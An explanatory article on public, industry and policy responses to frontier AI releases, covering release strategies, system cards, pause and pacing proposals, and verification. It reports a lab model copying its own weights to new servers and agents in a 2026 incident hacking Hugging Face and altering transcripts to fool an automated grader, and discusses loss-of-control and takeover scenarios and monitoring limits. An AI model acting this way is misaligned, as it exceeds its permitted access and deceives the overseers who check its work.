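# How AI researchers, commentators and policymakers respond to frontier model releases on catastrophic risk

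## Frontier model releases and the risks people argue about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. Since 2019, releases of such models by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firm DeepSeek have repeatedly set off public arguments about whether the new model brings a catastrophe closer and what companies and governments should do about it. Participants know very different things about the model and often mean different things by "risk".

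### Models and the ways companies release them

A "general-purpose" AI model can write, program, translate and answer questions, whereas older AI software did a single job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers make one. During training, software adjusts billions of numerical values, called the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the patterns in a very large body of data. Further training then shapes its behaviour. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies try.

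"Highest capability" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have used computing power as a stand-in. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer who finds a way to train with less computing power could reach the frontier without crossing that threshold. Apparently to address this problem, the law requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA). The European Union also starts from computing power, but *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, from the law firm CMS, explains that the European Commission may designate further models based on their capabilities.

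A model is released when people outside the developer get access to it, not when it is announced. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and a tension across the whole scale between reducing risk and concentrating power in a few firms.

With general access, anyone can use the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on machines the company controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for such controlled interfaces, which let a developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

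In a staged release, a company gives access to a model in steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes two ways to do this. A company can gradually increase the number of users, so that faults are found while few people can exploit them and the company can still update or shut down every copy. Or it can offer an API first and publish the weights later, if the API trial makes it confident that the model poses little risk. Some companies also block certain capabilities at first.

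When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it "open-weight", anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Bengio and colleagues say this benefits researchers and institutions with little money. They also point out that users can remove the safeguards more easily and use the model without being monitored, and that the developer can never recall the files.

A company can also withhold a model from the public while its own staff and selected partners use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. After the announcement, Anthropic gave access only to partner organisations, for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased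 AI model* accurately describes this as refusing to release the model to the public, though Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and others did have it.

### What developers publish

A system card is the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. The one for Mythos Preview is unusually long, at 245 pages. It describes how Anthropic trained the model and decided on its release, then reports tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, whether it could automate AI research, and how well it hacks. A long section covers alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developers intend. After that come scores on standard benchmarks. The card also includes an assessment by a psychiatrist.

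Some of the tests are automated question sets. In red-teaming, experts probe the model as an adversary would. In an uplift trial, researchers compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve without it or with older tools.

The company evaluates its own model, which is an obvious weakness. Mythos Preview outperformed rival models in 17 of 18 published comparisons, but R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) noted that every figure came from Anthropic and that nobody had independently verified them. Anthropic partly offset this weakness by also giving the model to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for particular dangers. But the company chooses what to publish, and even where SB 53 requires disclosure, it may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security.

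A safety framework is a standing policy that covers a developer's models in general. It ties safeguards to capability thresholds through if-then commitments, under which the company must take certain measures if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Bengio and colleagues summarise the version of OpenAI's framework in force in 2025, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. At the "High" level, a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place. At the "Critical" level, a model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

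Twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in how precisely they state their thresholds. At the end of that year, there were still few outside checks on whether companies followed them. The version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 still requires the company to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk than earlier versions did.

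### Four words for danger

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital services. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A cyberattack that closed a region's hospitals for two weeks and led to several hundred deaths would be catastrophic but not existential, because the region would recover. If AI systems took permanent control of the world from people, the harm would be existential even if nobody died in the takeover.

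People use "catastrophic" for a very wide range of harms. California's legislators set the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses two definitions in the same document. For regulators, it adopts much the same figures, but under its own framework the word refers to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company uses the second definition when it concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low", so a reader with California's threshold in mind will think the conclusion is about far smaller and more likely harms.

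The other distinction concerns who or what causes the harm. Misuse risk comes from people who use a model as a tool. Anthropic, for example, tests whether a model could help a small group with undergraduate science training make and spread a known pathogen. Loss-of-control risk comes from AI systems that act against the intentions of those responsible for them and that nobody can correct in time. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers to finish a task, and its operators might then be unable to shut the copies down. Bengio and colleagues report a weaker version of this in the laboratory, where a model that was given the opportunity copied the code and weights that researchers had presented to it as its own to new servers. Experts disagree widely about whether anything like this could happen at scale. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect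 that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour first.

The two can overlap, since a person could deliberately set a system loose, but the distinction still has practical consequences. In the AGORA text of SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. That clause seems to exclude a break-in where a criminal directs the model step by step, although many people feared this kind of attack from Mythos Preview.

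### One release, several verdicts

These dangers depend on different abilities, so a new model can sharply increase concern about one without changing concern about another. Anthropic reached separate conclusions about each danger for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic saw a "striking leap" in the model's hacking ability but little change on biological and chemical weapons. Experts valued the model's knowledge of published research but found it weak when a plan needed something new. In a trial, biology PhD graduates used it to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical shortcomings. Anthropic concluded from such weaknesses that the model did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons. The model might still save even experts substantial time on known weapons. The company put that risk at "very low but not negligible" because of its safeguards, which include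 automatic filters that work in real time.

Misalignment is the tendency of a model to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially all available measures, but in the same document it put the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models. Both claims can be true because a far more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves less often.

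Readers outside the company then focused on the risks that concerned them, so two people who both say that Mythos "raised the risk" may mean very different things. The columnist Thomas Friedman went from the model's hacking skill to a much larger claim, that "Superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area" (quoted in Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the same release for loss of control. Its *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* focuses on reckless and deceptive behaviour. Anthropic had seen nearly all of the severe cases in earlier internal versions of the model.

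### Who can see what on the first day

Laboratory staff know the most about a new model. They have used it for weeks, watched it in training and tried versions without safeguards. A few officials may know the next most. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview early, while in April 2026 it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had had any access, according to CMS, citing POLITICO.

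Some security specialists worked for Anthropic's partners, but the rest had to judge the model from Anthropic's description and had little they could check. Scientific American reported that 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched more than a week after the announcement, and Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of them.

Academic researchers usually start from the system card, because they cannot afford to train a comparable model and companies often have stronger systems internally than any they offer outside. With an open-weight release, a university with enough hardware can examine the model itself the same day. Commentators and campaigners work from the same public documents, and some acknowledge the limits of doing so. The cognitive scientist and critic Gary Marcus admitted that he had not been able to try Mythos and offered his views as "a few bets" (*What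 should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). Legislators rely mostly on testimony and the press. SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally, but those summaries go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. What the public sees depends almost entirely on the form of release, as anyone could try ChatGPT on its first day but hardly anyone could try Mythos.

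### Releases as political events

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) applies the term to fairly rare events, such as oil spills and earthquakes, that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. A policy window, described in John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), is the short period in which action becomes possible because a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Advocates who already have a proposal can use the window before it closes.

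A model release doesn't fit the first idea well, because the company picks the date and usually nobody has been hurt. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) extend the term to staged events such as product launches and apply it to ChatGPT, which drew 3.8 million tweets in about two months. They attribute much of the response to access, since people could test a free chatbot for themselves on the kind of writing that many of them did at work. Mythos Preview attracted wide attention because of a warning, even though almost no one could use it.

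The main cases since 2019 don't show a steady drift towards either openness or caution. OpenAI held back GPT-2 but later released far stronger models to the public. Among the latest cases, Anthropic covered Claude Fable 5 in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), and OpenAI set out the terms of access in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Reuters relayed the news about GPT-6 Astra's successor in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

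| Date | Model | Developer | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Staged release: smaller versions first, the full weights in November |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | General access, free, through a website |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Access for paying ChatGPT users; a waiting list for the API |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open weights |
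| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | General access, free users included |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Access for partner organisations only, for defensive security |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Release under a system card shared with Claude Mythos 5 |
| From 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Staged release: selected organisations first, then paying ChatGPT users and the API |
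| Reported 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Nothing: OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October |

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how much a model's test results reveal about harm in the world, when its maker designed most of the tests, and how much evidence a government should wait for before acting. Bengio and colleagues call the government's choice the "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

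Other disagreements would remain even with better evidence. Some people care most about misuse, others about loss of control, and others think both distract from harm AI already does. Restricting a model may protect the public, or it may give a few companies power that nobody else can inspect. A developer has commercial reasons to play down danger and perhaps also to advertise it, so people disagree about how much to trust its claims. They also disagree about whether a slowdown could last when a rival developer or another country might continue.

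All sides also tend to answer some questions of fact from memory. These include whether any release has changed what experts believe, or what the public believes for longer than a few weeks; whether a release caused the laws and orders that followed or they were already on their way; and whether the laboratories have ever built something different as a result.

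## The case for halting or slowing development

People who want to halt or slow frontier AI development usually argue from three premises. New models keep getting more capable, and the means of controlling them aren't keeping up. Competition stops any one developer from waiting for those controls to improve. Some of the possible harms are permanent, so there may be no chance to learn from a first mistake. They conclude that developers should stop, or at least slow down, until somebody has shown that going further is safe.

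### What a release adds to the argument

A release gives the most direct evidence about capability. When Anthropic reported the jump in hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders learned something about how fast models were improving, whatever they thought of the company's motives. They learned less about control, because Anthropic judged the model better aligned but also riskier, which could support either side.

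Better evidence about control comes from incidents inside the laboratories. The most important so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on its ability to exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the company's AI agents began to communicate through a shared software repository, then worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of some of the answers. Afterwards they altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader. Because the model had not been released, a rule that restricted only releases would not have prevented the incident.

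Competition seems to make long waits difficult but not impossible, so the premise about competition is too strong as people usually put it. A leading company can wait, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI suspended parts of its own training for a time in 2026. But Anthropic's staff and partners kept using Mythos Preview, and the company released another model in June.

Hardly any release provides evidence about whether the harm would be permanent. Publishing a model's weights is an exception, because the developer can't recall them. Otherwise, the claim of permanence rests on reasoning about what a system could do once it could outwit the people in charge of it. A long run of harmless releases doesn't refute that reasoning, because those who accept it expect early models to be harmless. Critics can fairly complain that this makes the argument very hard to test. Releases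 also can't settle how much proof of safety to demand, or from whom.

### The six-month letter

About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which drew worldwide attention. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

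The letter called for a pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key actors. If developers didn't agree to it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter didn't ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4 or to stop AI research in general.

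The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people eventually added their names. After Yann LeCun's name appeared on the list, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had not signed.

Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning research group, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He thought better models would help many people through new uses in education, health care and food production. He also saw no realistic way to stop every team from building larger models unless governments stepped in. He considered that worse, because governments pausing a technology they didn't understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. LeCun, who joined Ng in a public discussion that April, wanted governments to regulate products and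 leave research alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Other critics complained that it left out the harm AI was already doing.

Ng's point about lost benefits is only a limited objection to a six-month pause, since companies could have kept building products with GPT-4. His point about enforcement is much stronger. The signatories had anticipated it by calling on governments to intervene, and they cited earlier technologies that societies had held back, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. But commercial demand for those technologies was far lower than demand for AI was by 2023.

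Some signatories shared the critics' doubts. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports what early signatories said about their motives. Relatively few were mainly concerned about human extinction, and many didn't expect the pause to happen. They saw the letter as a way to raise the alarm about the pace of competition. The study was small and not peer reviewed, but it is a reason not to count all 30,000 signatures as support for a moratorium.

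No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow development, but he thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

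He has a point about laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time to work out how to inspect a training run. Fortune (2026) reported that, more than three years later, employees of the leading laboratories were still writing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately.

### Calls for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME article that March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like the conditions of the time was that everyone on Earth would die.

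Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. Without that care, it could kill them without hating them, because it might have other uses for the resources they depend on. Researchers in most fields learn what works by failing and trying again, but he argued that the first serious failure with such a system would leave nobody to try again. He expected a solution to take decades, so he saw little use in a six-month pause.

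He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He wrote that they should also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That passage drew the most outrage, though it follows from his premises. If one illegal training run could kill everyone, using force to prevent it seems no stranger than using force against other weapons of mass destruction. Readers who think the danger is far smaller have good reason to see the proposal itself as a cause of war.

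The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, once concentrated on technical work to make advanced AI safe. It now mostly tries to persuade the public and governments that development should stop. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, set out the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for a "frontier" model under California's SB 53. Owners of even fairly small clusters of AI chips would have to put them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient, since better methods would let developers train more capable models within the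 same limit on computing power.

The Future of Life Institute followed with a much shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. They would lift the ban only when there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, counted more than 50,000 signatories by November and described a bipartisan coalition. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

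The 2025 statement does not cover current models and has no expiry date. It is easier to support than the 2023 letter but harder to put into law, because nobody can identify the training run at which superintelligence begins. A developer could improve its models for years while sincerely denying that it had started building superintelligence. To enforce the ban, a government would need a measurable proxy for superintelligence, such as MIRI's proposed limit on computing power, and many of the 50,000 signatories might not support that.

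### The argument moves inside the laboratories

Senator Bernie Sanders has also called for a pause, but the most influential demands in 2026 came from companies that build frontier models, and nearly all of those demands were for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic argued that humanity would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, had to make the rules.

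On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported that chief executives and chief scientists were among the first signatories, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

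The frontier lab employees' open letter asks for less than many headlines implied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supported the request, but pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the employees had asked for preparations, not a change of speed now. Someone could sign it and still believe that the current speed is fine. Still, over a thousand people with inside knowledge thought that somebody might soon need a way to slow or halt development, and that none existed.

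In September, Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Left unchecked, this process, called recursive self-improvement, could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He presents this as a worry rather than a measured forecast.

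Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

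Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk agreed too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would not have stopped the July attack.

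*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November sequel, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Pachocki's common limits

A speed limit needs a measure of speed. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence". A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that the model has not trained on and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

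−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

Pachocki published years of OpenAI's internal figures, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where a lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent on a geometric average and GPT-4 about 40 per cent. A score of 0.7 would correspond to about 50 per cent.

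Pachocki argues that large new abilities appeared over these seemingly tiny decreases and that nobody could predict where. GPT-4 could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, and admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models become more aware of being evaluated.

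This is probably the best support so far for the premise that control is falling behind, because the chief scientist of a leading laboratory is describing the limits of his own company's tests. But it is still his judgement, and the published figures only measure prediction.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. He worried about the timing because AI could produce a rapid series of basic advances in training methods "as soon as 2027".

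### How pacing differs from a halt

A halt forbids a kind of work, no matter how careful the developer is. Pacing lets the work continue but limits how fast capabilities may grow, or requires certain safety measures before the next stage. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | What would end the restriction | What inspectors would have to check |
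|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months, used to write safety protocols | That nobody is training a more powerful model |
| Shutdown, March 2023 | All large training runs worldwide | No date or milestone | Where the large clusters of chips are, and that they are off |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Whether a project is heading for superintelligence, under a definition yet to be agreed |
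| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Nothing yet; the aim is to build the tools |
| Three-step plan, September 2026 | The rate at which capabilities improve | No single end point; safety checks as development continues | How each company trains, tests and protects its models |
| Common limits, November 2026 | Progress past an agreed capability level | A milestone in monitoring | Each developer's score on a comparable test, and whether the milestone has been met |

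Pachocki's version of pacing is closer to a halt than Amodei's. A developer that reaches the limit must stop there until the monitoring milestone is met, and if that never happens, pacing becomes a halt. Alaga and Schuett had already proposed a similar scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They resume when they have adequate safeguards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a single auditor for all of them, or law.

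Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes that safe development is possible, or why he trusts his company to notice if it isn't. He wants Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined it. If Amodei would accept such a pause, he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about diplomacy. Otherwise, they disagree about the danger itself, which a treaty wouldn't resolve.

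### Would rivals simply continue?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

Whether that is really their position depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a company values winning at 10, a joint pause at 0 and a loss of control at −100. If it puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it prefers to race even when its rival pauses. At 15 per cent, racing alone is worth −6.5, so it prefers to pause as long as its rival does too. The numbers are invented, but they show how an alarming release or incident could turn companies that want to race into companies that would prefer to stop if they could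 trust each other.

States face a similar choice. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and uncertainty about whether there is any prize to win. Depending on the conditions, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being tricked, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In the last case, according to the column, greater fear of catastrophe makes the laggard stop, but having fewer chips does not.

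Amodei appears to be planning for the possibility that a lagging rival speeds up. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them breathing room, and he supports controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The columnist sees a contradiction in asking America to slow down and extend its lead at the same time, though both are possible because the lead also depends on how fast China moves. But measures to hold China back make the third step of Amodei's plan harder, because it needs China's cooperation. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. President Trump also rejected it, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

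Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, so there is time to slow down. Supporters of a halt also argue that a country can't win a race to build something it can't control. This second reply is persuasive to readers who already accept Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, but to few others. Neither reply helps much against a rival that thinks the risk is small.

In a September essay that Willison (2026) excerpted, Pachocki called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. If careless developers are going to build dangerous AI anyway, careful ones may need better AI to protect infrastructure from it. But Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and by November he was asking for limits.

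### Hardware that piles up

Another objection is that a pause in training could make the next jump in capability larger. Companies would keep making and improving chips during the pause, so developers could train a far larger model than the last one as soon as it ended. People call this stock of unused computing power a hardware overhang. OpenAI used the idea in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) to argue that starting sooner might lead to a slower and safer transition.

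Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year. After a six-month pause, the next run could be twice as large as the last, a modest increase. After a two-year pause, it could be sixteen times as large, and society would have missed the intermediate models it might have learned from. The objection that a pause leads to a sudden jump is therefore weak against the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, but strong against a pause of several years that doesn't limit chip production.

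Yudkowsky and MIRI's proposal would largely prevent a build-up of chips during a pause because it would control chips as well. If investors expected a long pause, demand for chips would also fall, since few companies would buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware they couldn't use. But research ideas could also accumulate during a pause. Pachocki notes that simple improvements in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If AI systems found many of them during a pause, a developer could make a large leap afterwards with the hardware it already had. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

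Pacing should leave less of an overhang, because developers keep training and use new hardware as it arrives. Pachocki's successive limits would also divide the leap at the end into smaller steps, since a developer with a large stock of chips would still have to stop at the next limit. If companies withheld only their releases, as Musk suggested, capabilities would accumulate inside the laboratories, where the public couldn't see them.

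### Checking a promise to slow

In June, Anthropic itself argued against trusting such promises. It said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026) and that whoever quietly continues while others pause could inherit the lead. The company concluded that a slowdown is credible only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and each can verify that the others have stopped.

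To verify a halt, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and, harder to establish, what they are doing. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The column compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. A complete shutdown of large clusters would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on training that left the same machines running for customers. It would also be far more disruptive, since people would lose services they already use.

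Inspectors need to see inside the companies to check pacing. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to have this access, and he compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. Amodei partly accepts this, since he wants regulation that covers all American frontier companies, including those unwilling to cooperate. Until such regulation exists, evaluators can report a breach but have no power to stop it.

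Evaluators may also get less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz wrote after the November essay that they were not getting the full access of an employee, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic was paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A payment that large is a reason to want the evaluator to be accountable to someone other than Anthropic, even though companies also pay their financial auditors.

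Inspectors could check a model's perplexity, but the measure does not yet work across companies. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses Pachocki named: developers use different test data, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and the measure misses improvements made after initial training, including the reasoning methods behind much of the recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

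A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, still thought perplexity was a much better measure than computing power alone, because more efficient training accounts for a large part of the acceleration. Pachocki had suggested using other measurements alongside it. A limit that combined several would be harder to evade, but developers would first have to agree on them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the proposal didn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Companies have no limit to follow yet, because Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

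## The developers' case for releasing in stages

Pacing would limit what companies build. OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued for a less drastic safety measure, in which companies keep building but control who gets a new model and when.

OpenAI calls the general idea iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the company argued that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people, institutions and lawmakers time to adapt, and lets the developer learn from real use while mistakes are still small. An earlier OpenAI report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), applies similar reasoning to a single family of models, where a developer can study the risks and benefits of one size before publishing the next. Anthropic put more emphasis on helping defenders. A model that can break into software can also find the flaws that need fixing, so the company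 wanted people who maintain important software to have the model before attackers did. Both companies also hoped to set norms. OpenAI offered its handling of GPT-2 as a test case for other developers, and Anthropic invited others to help set standards for the industry.

These aims can conflict. A company finds more faults when many people use a model, but a wide release gives attackers access on the same day as everyone else. If the company gives only defenders access, they get a head start, but the company learns much less about ordinary use and the public cannot start adapting to the model.

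### GPT-2 and the nine-month experiment

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version about a twelfth of the size.

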